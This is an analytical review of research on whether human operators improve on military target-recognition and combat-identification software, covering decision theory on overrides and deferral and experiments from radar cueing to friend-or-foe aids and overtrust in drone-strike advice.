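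Byun and Wilder also show why correlation matters more when the person doesn't know how good the machine is. If she knew exactly how its output related to the truth and to her own evidence, she could benefit from any new information in it. If she knows only that it is somewhat informative, she can still guarantee an improvement when her errors and the machine's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, she can do so only if the machine is good enough, and her own evidence poor enough, to outweigh the shared error. The improvement guaranteed is augmentation, which means she will do better than she would alone, but not necessarily better than the machine.

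### Private information

People can also help by knowing something the machine doesn't. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however good its record.

Suppose an operator hears on the radio that allied soldiers captured two launchers and are driving them back along a certain road. The software correctly labels both vehicles as launchers but cannot detect who is inside. She can correct both errors, and the message gives her no reason to override anything else. For overrides based on that message, c is high and f is close to zero.

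Campagner and colleagues treat broken-leg cases as relatively uncommon. In their framework, the value of overrides depends on whether a person finds real cases more often than "fabricating exceptions". An operator who has once saved a friendly convoy may start to see friendly convoys where there are none. The machine can also gain information that only the operator had. If the army feeds the positions of captured vehicles into the software, the machine can make the same correction, and the operator then needs other knowledge to justify her override.

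### Knowing when the machine is wrong

Even without private information, a person can improve on a machine if she can tell which of its answers to doubt. The machine's confidence may help her do that.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people recruited online. Each watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer. In four of the five groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, and these four differed only in how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

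When that probability was 0.50, the AI's confidence was uninformative, and people were right 67% of the time after seeing its advice, almost the same as the AI alone. At 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, they were right 69%, 73% and 78% of the time. A fifth group used an AI that was right only 55% of the time, but for which that probability was 0.99. They were also right 78% of the time, so they made better decisions than people using the more accurate AI with uninformative confidence.

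The gain at 0.99 is real complementarity, since people started at 53% and the AI at 66%. But it is somewhat smaller than it could have been. By Li and Steyvers's formula, people should have reached about 82% by following the AI when it was confident and their own judgment otherwise, if their errors were independent of the AI's.

In Li and Steyvers's theory, the person switches to her own answer whenever the machine's chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is lower than hers. To do this, she must know both chances. Participants in their study had an unusually good opportunity to learn them because they saw the correct answer after every trial. An operator may never find out what was in a vehicle after the strike. The results also apply to machines that make many errors. If a machine is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, better confidence estimates can improve accuracy very little.

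### Overlapping information

The model by Amin and colleagues includes both shared clues and human mistakes. The person and the machine each estimate a quantity by averaging their clues, and the loss is the squared error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has, and the machine improves by collecting more clues.

In this model, an ideal person would count each clue once, so she could never make the machine's estimate worse and would improve it whenever she had a clue the machine lacked. Amin and colleagues therefore study someone who makes a mistake called correlation neglect. She treats the machine's advice as independent of what she knows, so she counts shared clues twice. In the earlier example, where the machine had nine clues and the person had one of them, counting that clue twice would lower d′ from 3 to 2.89.

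Let τₕ and τₘ be the precision of the person's and the machine's evidence (the inverse of the variance of its noise), τ₀ the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, and T the sum of all three. The expected loss is 1/(τ₀ + τₕ) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τₘ) for the machine alone. For the person who uses the machine's advice and neglects the correlation, it is

1/T + 2λτₘ/T²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. The machine starts to help when its precision reaches τₘ = (τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1), where the team's loss equals the person's. It should replace the person once it is precise enough that its loss alone equals the team's. The team outperforms both the person and the machine only when the machine's precision is between these two values.

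With τ₀ and τₕ both equal to 1, the thresholds are:

| Overlap (λ) | The machine starts to help at | The machine should replace the person at |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any precision | 2.56 |
| 45% | any precision | 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.40 | 1.00 |

At 25% overlap, the person makes the machine's results worse only if it is more than two and a half times as precise as she is. At 67%, the team is best only while the two are fairly evenly matched. Above 75%, the team is never best. At 85%, for example, the machine's advice starts to help the person only when the machine is 1.40 times as precise as she is. The machine alone already outperforms her by then, so the army should use whichever of the two is better alone.

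Overlap with the software is presumably high for an operator who watches its video feed and low for an observer on a nearby hill. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant when an AI improves using the same information, but that new sensors can change it. For example, overlap rises if engineers connect the software to radio intercepts that only the operator used to hear.

The upper threshold comes entirely from correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues describe automation as ultimately unavoidable if AI improves while people's use of it doesn't, but training or a display that separates new evidence from shared evidence would raise the threshold. The model may also overstate the person's ability, since it assumes she knows exactly how precise her own evidence and the machine's are. An operator who distrusts a good machine, or who stops paying attention, would have different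 thresholds.

### No free lunch

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for combining two parties' opinions without knowing how they are related can do worse than the *less accurate* party. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same party. The proof assumes that both parties give probabilities and that both are calibrated, so that of all the objects to which the machine gives a probability of 0.9, exactly 90% are targets.

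Consider the natural rule of following whoever is more confident, applied to these 150 objects:

| Objects | Machine's probability | Person's probability | Actual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |

Following whichever party is more confident can produce more errors than either party makes alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. In a hypothetical case, a person and a machine each estimate the probability that each of 150 objects is a target. Each gives 0.9 to 100 objects, of which 90 are targets, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 10 are targets, so each is wrong about 20 objects. They disagree about 20 objects, and the more confident party is wrong every time. Both are also wrong about 10 other objects, so the rule makes 30 errors. This can happen because calibration measures how often the machine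 is right across all the objects it rates 0.9, not just those where the person disagrees.

The theorem allows one exception. A team can safely follow one party by default and let the other overrule it only when that other party is certain. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because the two may disagree in exactly the cases where that probability is wrong. The exception supports a narrow veto for an operator who knows, rather than merely feels sure, that a vehicle is friendly, since the proof requires that her certainty never be mistaken.

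The theorem is about guarantees, so a particular team may still do well. It also covers only rules that use nothing but the two probabilities, whereas an operator can look at the image and think about the situation. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. One is for the person and the algorithm to make independent errors, and the other is to have data on how both have done on the same cases. They think independence is hard to ensure, so they put more hope in the data.

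### Deferral

Deferral uses such data to decide which cases the operator sees, which limits how many correct outputs she can wrongly reverse. Suppose a machine is wrong about 100 of 10,000 objects and sends her 200 of them, including 50 of its errors. Total errors fall from 100 to 80 if she gets 30 of the 200 wrong, but rise to 110 if she gets 60 wrong. She therefore helps as long as she is wrong on less than 25% of the cases she receives. If she instead reviewed all 10,000 objects and corrected the same 50 errors, she would help only if she reversed fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs.

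In theory, the best rule sends a case to the person whenever she is more likely than the machine to be right about it. This differs from sending her the cases the machine is least sure of, because she may find those just as hard. Deferral can therefore achieve complementarity only if the person is better on some kinds of case and the machine is better on others. Researchers in "learning to defer", which Campagner and colleagues trace to Madras and co-authors in 2018, train the rule on examples that include the person's answer, the machine's answer and the correct answer. Campagner and colleagues also cite a proof by De Toni and co-authors that achieving complementarity this way is computationally infeasible in general, although researchers may still find a useful rule for a particular task.

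In practice, selecting the right cases has been difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-machine pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or machine alone, whichever was better. Perfect selection would have gained more than ten points.

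An army would also need cases with known answers, and those it has will come largely from test ranges and past wars, whose vehicles and decoys may not resemble the next enemy's. Amin and colleagues point out that the theory usually treats the person's accuracy as fixed. But an operator who receives only 200 cases in 10,000, all of them difficult, may judge them less accurately than she did when the engineers were collecting their data.

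## Experiments with operators searching sensor imagery

Military researchers have been comparing people with and without target-recognition software since at least 1980. Their experiments could in principle measure the quantities in the override inequality: how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the operator corrects, and how many of its correct answers the operator changes to wrong ones. For most of the experiments, the researchers reported only whether the operator did better with the software than without it. In several cases they could hardly have reported more, because the software marked places in the image and left the operator to identify what was there.

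### Four boxes on a radar image

Cueing marks where to look without saying what is there. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested it on the search for mobile missile launchers. Twelve volunteers at a US Air Force base viewed 180 radar images twice, once plain and once with four white boxes drawn by a detection algorithm. Nine had taken part in similar experiments, but none had used radar on operations. Every image contained a Scud launcher, a German truck chosen because it resembles one, and a communications van. The vehicles stood in an open field, beside a line of trees, or among scattered pines. The volunteers had to click on the launcher and could click outside the boxes.

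The operators found the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without the boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. The boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. Confidence rose most among the pines, from 3.1 to 3.8, but accuracy there was 63% without the boxes and 62% with them.

See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit because they prefer operators who trust their own work to equally accurate ones who don't. That seems wrong for a weapon, because a commander may use the operator's confidence to decide whether to fire. When the boxes marked both the launcher and the similar truck among the pines, observers clicked on the launcher only 53% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.3. When the launcher was beside the treeline and there were no boxes, they were right 80% of the time and gave almost the same confidence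 rating, 4.2.

The experiment has no score for the machine alone because the machine never chose a launcher. The software was designed to work in three stages. The first measured how much each part of the image stood out from its background, the second grouped bright pixels into candidate objects, and the third would have classified the candidates. The developers had too few images to train the third stage, so nobody ran it. The observers saw the four strongest candidates from the second stage, with nothing to show which was most likely to be the launcher.

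In a third of the images, the launcher was in none of the four boxes, so a classifier choosing among the boxes on its own could have been right at most 67% of the time. Observers working without help were right more often than that. But this limit is weak evidence of the algorithm's accuracy, because the researchers picked the images so that a third of them would have only false cues.

### Good cues or easy images

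See and colleagues then split the results by what the boxes had marked. The table gives the percentage of launchers found.

| What the boxes marked | Open field | Treeline | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| None of the vehicles | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

They conclude that an aid is worse than none when all its cues are false, and better than none when it marks all three vehicles. This may be true, but the table doesn't establish it. The rows with boxes each cover a different set of 60 images, while the row without boxes averages all 180. Launchers that the algorithm missed may have been harder for anyone to see. If the images differed in difficulty and the boxes had no effect on accuracy, the results would look much like these, with different scores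 in each row but an overall accuracy of 79% both with and without boxes.

The open-field results give a reason to suspect this. Observers found every launcher when all the boxes were wrong, but only 86% when all three vehicles had boxes, and false cues are unlikely to have helped. The observers had seen the same 60 images without boxes. Comparing the results for each set with and without boxes would have settled the matter and followed Eckstein and Irvine's advice to isolate the effect of the help, but the published analysis doesn't make that comparison.

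If the 88% does reflect the cues, a simple explanation is that boxes around the truck and the van, though counted as false alarms, showed observers roughly where the launcher was. The briefing had told them to look for three bright returns close together, the longest of which would be the launcher.

### False alarms per image

The algorithm marked up to 51 candidates in a single image. See and colleagues showed only four because the earlier experiments they reviewed suggested that operators could not cope with more than four false alarms.

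In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and co-authors, operators designated the right target 67% of the time, both without an automatic screener and with one that gave three false alarms per image. They reached 90% when the screener gave one false alarm and 93% when it gave none. In a 1980 experiment, Fulkerson compared images without boxes to images with a box around the true target and one, four or eight false boxes. Operators did significantly better than without boxes only when there was one false box. Results with four false boxes didn't differ significantly from results with one, and Fulkerson took this to mean that four was acceptable. This is weak support for a limit of four, since Jauer's operators gained nothing from a screener that gave three false alarms per image.

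These figures also show how the operator's contribution can disappear. Suppose a screener always boxes the target and adds one false box. Without a person or some further clue, it would have to guess, and would be right half the time. An operator who is right 90% of the time adds a great deal. If the screener stops making false alarms, its single box is always right, and an operator who designates the target 93% of the time is now responsible for every error. (Whether Jauer's screener always boxed the target is another matter, so this is an illustration and not a reading of that experiment.)

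De Maio and Becker (1994) varied how often software missed targets and raised false alarms in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*. Twelve US Army aviators in a helicopter simulator compiled lists of enemy vehicles to pass on to others. They either searched by hand with an infrared sensor or used one of four versions of software that had already searched the area. In a scene with ten targets, the best version at its strict setting found six on average and added 0.6 false alarms. The worst version at its lenient setting found nine and added 19.8, so about two-thirds of its detections were cows, rocks, dead trees or wrecked vehicles.

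The software substantially reduced the crew's exposure time, and the lists made with it were as accurate as those made by hand. What the aviators added to the software must have depended on the version. The lenient version left them many false alarms to delete, whereas the strict one left almost none, and its main fault was that it missed four targets. An aviator could find those only by searching the imagery again, which would use up some of the time saved.

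Users' opinions follow a similar pattern. In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) had people rate software with various error rates. The raters saw obvious tactical value only when the software found at least 70% of targets and made no more than about one false alarm per image. Even the best versions scored only about 60 out of 100. In *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998), four operators tried recognition software aboard radar surveillance aircraft. All four called it useful and three recommended adding it to their displays, but nobody measured whether it made them more accurate. Ratings like these are poor evidence of accuracy, since the observers in the launcher experiment felt surer without finding more launchers.

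### Telling analysts how reliable the software is

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and a simulated ATR system put red rectangles around some of the objects. Before each set of 12 images, the analysts learned what share of the rectangles marked real targets: 80%, 50% or 33%. They also viewed mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles, so each result has its own baseline, which avoids the problem in See and colleagues' table.

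| Share of rectangles on real targets | Hit rate without ATR | Hit rate with ATR | False alarm rate without ATR | False alarm rate with ATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

The analysts marked more targets and more non-targets with the best ATR, and fewer of both with the worst. The change in d′ from adding the ATR did not differ significantly between the three levels, and Setter and colleagues describe the changes as close to zero. They conclude that the software changed the analysts' response criterion, not their ability to tell targets from other objects. Their table of d′ values subtracts in the opposite direction from their other columns, so the significance test is more reliable than the individual entries. With only 12 analysts, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in d′, and the effect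 on false alarms was of borderline statistical significance.

Judged by hits alone, the best ATR improved the analysts' performance by 13 percentage points. They might have achieved much of that improvement without it if they had been told to be less cautious.

An analyst who made full use of an informative ATR would do better than this. She would need less evidence to call an object a target if it was inside a rectangle, and more if it was outside. If the rectangles mostly fall on real targets, hits should rise by more than false alarms, which would show up as a higher d′. Setter and colleagues expect such a gain from software that gives a separate confidence for each object. Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots supports this expectation, but Setter and colleagues didn't test it in their own experiment.

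The paper has no machine-alone score either. It gives the ATR's reliability, which is the share of its rectangles that were right, but not its hit rate, which is the share of targets it marked. If the ATR marks five objects and four are targets, its reliability is 80% regardless of how many targets the image contains. Its hit rate is 100% if the image contains four targets and 44% if it contains nine.

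Analysts with the 33% ATR missed more targets than they had missed without it, although analysts who know that an ATR is poor could ignore it and do as well as they would alone. Wickens and Dixon proposed a general threshold for this kind of harm in 2005. They pooled earlier experiments and found that automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none, according to *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008). The Israeli result doesn't fit this threshold neatly, since the 50% ATR made almost no difference, though "reliability" may not mean the same thing in both studies. The threshold marks the point where a person starts to gain from the machine. Even well above it, the machine alone could do better than the two together.

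### Soldiers, gunners and objects without a cue

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers search a virtual environment for simulated people and say whether each was hostile. An automatic system highlighted some of the people. The system improved detection, especially at night, when the task was harder. The soldiers were also better at telling hostile from friendly figures when the system had highlighted them.

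The system didn't label anyone, but in some conditions it was more likely to highlight hostile figures, and in others friendly ones. A highlight was therefore a clue to identity. The soldiers' criterion shifted with this bias, but by less than it should have, a common pattern that psychologists call "sluggish beta". Beta (β) is the ratio by which the evidence must favour "hostile" before the observer says it. To minimize total errors, the observer should set

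β = share of friendly figures / share of hostile figures

among those highlighted. If they are half and half, β is 1, and the soldier should say whichever the evidence favours. If 80% are hostile, β is 0.25, so he should say "hostile" even when what he sees favours "friendly" by as much as four to one (but no more).

Whether sluggishness is a fault therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the best β rises from 0.25 back to 1. A soldier who only partly follows the system's bias may then make more mistakes but do less harm.

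Cues can also draw attention away from what they don't mark. In 2007, Chen and Terrence simulated a tank gunner who also had to look after a robotic vehicle and answer the radio. Reliable cues to hostile targets improved the gunnery and the other tasks. But gunners with cues detected significantly fewer neutral targets, which the software didn't mark. Chen and Terrence think the gunners spent less time looking at the gunnery display. A person whose job is to notice bystanders might therefore notice fewer of them when the software is good at finding enemies.

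When the two researchers made the cues unreliable in the 2008 experiment, gunners who described themselves as good at controlling their attention suffered more from cues with many false alarms, while those who described themselves as poor at it suffered more from cues that missed targets. A single threshold for an army's software may therefore not suit all its gunners.

### The ship experiments

Three experiments from 1990 and 1991, described by See and colleagues, come closest to testing complementarity. People viewed infrared images of seven kinds of ship, and software recommended an identification for each image. They could accept it or choose another. The researchers set the software's accuracy in advance, so they knew the machine-alone score. If the software was right 90% of the time, for example, people using it did better than the machine alone if they were right more than 90% of the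 time.

Weisgerber and Savage set the software's accuracy at 50%, 70% or 90%. People identified more ships correctly with the software than without it at every accuracy level and every distance. Kibbe and Weisgerber used the same levels and allowed between two and eight seconds per image. The gain from using the software was statistically significant only at 70% and 90%, and extra time made no difference to people's accuracy. Adams set the software's accuracy at 60% or 90% and found the largest gain when the software was more accurate and the image was badly distorted.

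See and colleagues' review compares aided with unaided performance in these experiments but gives no percentages for aided performance, so it doesn't show whether people using the software did better than the software alone. The pattern can occur without complementarity. Suppose someone who can identify half of the distorted ships alone copies the software every time. If the software is 90% accurate, her accuracy rises by 40 percentage points, though she contributes nothing to the result. She would also gain most when the software was accurate and the images were bad, as Adams's participants did.

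In Kibbe and Weisgerber's experiment, the best software saved only about 0.3 seconds per ship. Ratches's much larger time saving for aided recognition and the helicopter crews' shorter exposure come from tasks where people first had to search for the target. In a 1997 experiment with black silhouettes, Entin and Entin found that people took about 25% longer with the software, perhaps because they stopped to check its closest match and confidence.

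That experiment and an earlier one with Serfaty also fixed the machine's performance. The machine marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects, which gives a d′ of 2.56 or 1.53. People again did better with the machine than without it, but here too the review gives no figures to show whether they did better than the machine alone.

Even a clear win for the team would call for some caution if the researchers had simulated the software. De Maio and Becker, for example, decided by a random draw whether the software detected each object, with small adjustments for distance and type, so its errors had little to do with what an aviator found difficult. A real algorithm is more likely to fail on the vehicles that people also find hard, so a simulation with random errors overstates how much a person adds.

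### Hunting mines at sea

In *On Human Perception and Automatic Target Recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) used sonar images from a mine-search exercise at sea. At a NATO research centre in Italy, they tried several ways of dividing the images between operators and algorithms, and compared the recognition performance of each division with the effort it required from the operators.

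This design is more useful to a navy than a single comparison of aided and unaided people. If the range of human effort goes down to zero, it includes the machine alone, and readers can see how much accuracy each additional hour of an operator's time adds. Williams and colleagues say that navies could adopt their strategies at minimal cost and might improve performance significantly. But they are describing systems that have no automation yet, so the gain is over people working alone and isn't evidence that the operators improved on the best algorithm.

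### Which results have aged

The real algorithms in these experiments are now out of date. The 1997 detector compared each part of a radar image with its surroundings and had no working classifier, so its failure to box any vehicle in some images doesn't show how a modern detector would perform. See and colleagues expected people to stay in the process in the near term because algorithms produced too many false alarms. That was reasonable given the software they had, but applying it to current software requires new evidence.

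Limits such as one or four false alarms per image are also partly out of date. People still have to look at each box, so many false alarms will waste their time. But the right limit depends on the image, the time available and what the boxes mark, so an engineer shouldn't copy it from a 1980 experiment.

The findings about people are more likely to last, because most don't depend on a particular algorithm. Setter and colleagues' analysts responded to what they had been told about the ATR's reliability, and any software can come with a reliability figure. The shift of attention away from uncued objects doesn't depend on a particular algorithm either. The finding that operators became more confident but not more accurate comes from one experiment with a real but obsolete detector, so it should be retested before anyone relies on it.

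The main gap is the lack of tests with highly accurate software. The best software in the ship experiments was wrong once in ten images, which gave people regular practice at finding its errors. Those results don't show how an operator behaves when the software is wrong once in a thousand. Although the soldiers' experiment is from 2017, it also varied a simulated system and compared the soldiers with and without it.

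Claims about current military software are more favourable to the machine. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that soldiers who could identify close to 70% of threats on flashcards often became gunners, and that the Army's software could now identify more than 90% of such images. Murray made this claim in an interview, and flashcards don't reproduce the dust, decoys and civilian lorries that gunners may encounter. If his figures are roughly right, though, the software already in the Army's vehicles is about as accurate as the automated aid in the ship experiments' 90% condition. To find out what its gunners add, the Army would have to test the software alone, the gunners alone and the gunners with the software on the same images, and publish all three scores.

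## Experiments on friend-or-foe decisions

A gunner's recognition software infers what a vehicle is from how it looks, whereas combat identification aids send a signal to the possible target and wait for a reply that only friendly equipment can give. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (Kogler, 2003) describes the version that the US Army was developing for foot soldiers after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 Americans. A soldier points his rifle at a figure and triggers a laser on the weapon, which sends a coded query. If the figure has a working transponder on its helmet, the transponder replies by radio and the aid indicates "friend". If no valid reply comes back, it indicates "unknown".

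### What "unknown" means

An enemy gives no valid reply, but neither does a civilian, an ally whose army never bought the system, or a comrade with a flat battery. How many of the "unknowns" are enemies depends on who else is in the area:

share of enemies among "unknowns" = E / (E + C + sF)

Suppose a patrol meets 10 enemy fighters, 30 civilians and 60 friendly soldiers, and 5% of the friends' transponders fail to reply. The aid returns "unknown" for those 3 friends and for all the enemies and civilians, 43 people in total, of whom only 10, or 23%, are enemies. Repairing every transponder would raise that share only to 25%, because the civilians would still be "unknown". Better engineering protects friends, but when civilians are present, a missing reply still doesn't show that someone is hostile.

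The mistake is easy to make. The aid gives two answers and the soldier has two choices, so if "friend" means "don't shoot", "unknown" can come to mean "shoot". The aid's faults also make shooting a friend more likely, since a friend with a broken transponder shows up as "unknown". Kogler mentions an estimate that the infantry hardware was nearly 99% reliable, but warns that reliability in use is often much lower, partly because some friendly troops won't have the equipment.

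### Students searching for camouflaged soldiers

Dzindolet (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, studied how people rely on imperfect aids, using a simpler task than telling friend from foe. Ninety-one college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was 27%, and the rate of disuse (not relying on it when it was right) was 13%. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

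That doesn't by itself show that the students trusted the aid too much. Anyone who gives sensible weight to advice will be wrong more often when the advice is wrong. The students would also have misjudged some of the slides in that 27% without help. Kogler cites a more worrying result from the same experiment, that the students weren't especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was.

The two rates also allow a rough comparison with the aid alone. In the terms of the override inequality, the students corrected 73% of the aid's errors and spoiled 13% of its correct answers. If those averages held for all three aids, the scores would be:

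| Aid alone | Student with aid |
|---|---|
| 60% | 81% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 86% |

On these figures, the students were more accurate than the aid alone if it was right less than about 85% of the time, and less accurate than the aid if it was right more often. The students with the 90% aid may have rejected fewer of its correct answers than the average suggests, which would put their accuracy above 86%. But to match the aid, they would have had to reject no more than about 8% of its correct answers.

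### Soldiers with live ammunition

Kogler's own experiment was closer to combat. Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds from M16 rifles at pop-up silhouettes between 75 and 200 metres away. In each run they faced ten threats in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friends in standard Army camouflage. Each silhouette stayed up for three or four seconds or until a bullet hit it. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the 2% goggles produced conditions close to dusk.

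The soldiers worked without an aid, with a simulated aid that recognized all five friends, or with one that recognized three of the five. The last, which Kogler calls 60% reliable, gave "unknown" for the other two friends and for all ten threats. He told the soldiers which aid they had and instructed them to shoot every threat on sight while minimizing fire on friends and non-combatants.

Adding up the individual results gives these totals. Each row covers 60 appearances of a friend and 120 of a threat for each aid:

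| Light let through | Friends fired on: no aid | Friends fired on: 60% aid | Friends fired on: 100% aid | Threats missed: no aid | Threats missed: 60% aid | Threats missed: 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 | 12 |

Without an aid, the soldiers fired on a third of the friends in good light and two-thirds in the worst light. With the perfect aid, they fired on none. The 60% aid cut the rate by about half or more at every light level, though the reduction was statistically significant only with the darkest goggles. Neither aid had a significant effect on missed threats or on the time soldiers took to fire, even though querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average.

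Kogler concludes that an unreliable aid may increase friendly fire if soldiers misuse it, and sees signs of misuse in the darkest condition, where soldiers said they relied mostly on the aid. The individual scores suggest a smaller problem. No soldier with the 60% aid fired on more than two friends in a run, and two is the number the aid failed to recognize. If those were the friends they fired on, they shot at 38%, 50% and 71% of the unrecognized friends, from the brightest condition to the darkest. Soldiers with no aid shot at 33%, 37% and 68% of all friends. In that case, a friend with a dead transponder was slightly more likely to be shot at than if nobody had an aid, and soldiers with the aid never fired on the friends it recognized.

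Some of that extra danger would have remained even if the soldiers had used the aid perfectly. Two-thirds of all the silhouettes were threats, compared with five-sixths of the "unknowns", so an "unknown" was more likely than the average silhouette to be a threat. But there were no civilians on the range. On the street in the earlier example, if soldiers had learned to treat "unknown" as a sign of a threat, most of the people they shot would not be threats.

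Kogler doesn't compare the soldiers with the aid alone, and strictly the aid can't decide alone because it never recommends firing. The nearest equivalent is a weapon that fires on every "unknown". With the 60% aid, it would have fired on 72 of the 180 friends and missed none of the 360 threats. The soldiers fired on 38 friends and missed 44 threats, so they made 82 errors to the machine's 72. They are still the better choice if firing on a friend is more than about 1.3 times as bad as missing a threat (44 more threats missed / 34 fewer friends fired on), which few armies would dispute.

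With the perfect aid, the weapon would have made no errors, whereas the soldiers missed 32 threats. This comparison is a little unfair to the soldiers as judges of identity, because Kogler couldn't tell whether they had held their fire out of doubt or run out of time, and because a real weapon would also have to find and hit its targets.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler's soldiers knew how reliable their aid was, but soldiers in the field may have to guess. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian defence research project, summarizes experiments by Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli on whether telling people the aid's reliability helps. Participants used a simulated rifle-mounted aid. The researchers worked out the best response criterion for each condition, given how many targets were hostile and how serious each kind of error was, and measured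 how far participants' actual criterion departed from it. This tests over-reliance better than counting how often people agree with the aid, because people should often agree with a good aid.

People found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but beliefs about reliability were only weakly related to reliance. When the researchers disclosed the aid's true reliability, people trusted and relied on it appropriately. A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and how it gave its answer, to test whether simulated aids could fairly represent real prototypes. These details changed how much people said they trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing people's behavior.

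Bryant's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and "appropriate" reliance can still fall short of the ideal. In Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson's later experiment with highlighted figures, for example, soldiers moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

It also matters which figure people are given. In the earlier patrol example, the aid recognizes 95% of friends, and 23% of unknowns are enemies. A soldier needs the second figure to interpret an "unknown". But that figure changes whenever the patrol turns into a busier street, so a manufacturer couldn't print it on the device, and someone would have to estimate it for each operation.

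Telling people how reliable the aid is mainly helps them set their criterion, but in a third Canadian experiment, a display that faded the aid's symbol as its reliability fell also increased their sensitivity. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both its reliability and the target's identity than when the display showed the two separately.

A more elaborate display did less well. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) analysed the decisions of 29 American soldiers in virtual reality. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away in friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. The soldier had to decide which side it was on while watching nearby windows for a civilian. A box surrounded the figure, and in two of the three conditions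 the soldier also saw an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, though they had expected both to improve accuracy and the dots to work best. With only the box, soldiers judging unblended camouflage were more reluctant to answer "enemy" than "friendly", and so were wrong less often when they did answer "enemy". With either display on, this caution disappeared for figures that started far away. Without a display, 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers about distant, unblended figures were wrong, compared with 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar.

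These last figures are unreliable. The uncertainty interval for the dots overlaps the one for the box alone, and the interval printed beside the bar's 39% runs from 1% to 22%, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint. If the pattern is real, it matters more than the unchanged average, because a wrong "enemy" answer can kill a friend. Gardony and colleagues think it shows that soldiers trusted the display more when they could see less. They give no score for the display alone, so we can't tell whether soldiers were right to trust it.

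### Random advice and public samples

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants in a simulated drone mission random advice from a robot. The researchers first showed participants pictures of the civilian victims of drone strikes and warned them that the robot could be wrong. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which it showed and whether to fire a missile. The robot, present in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their minds.

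When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in well over half of cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about 50%. They also grew more confident when the robot happened to agree. Making the robot more humanlike had at most a modest effect.

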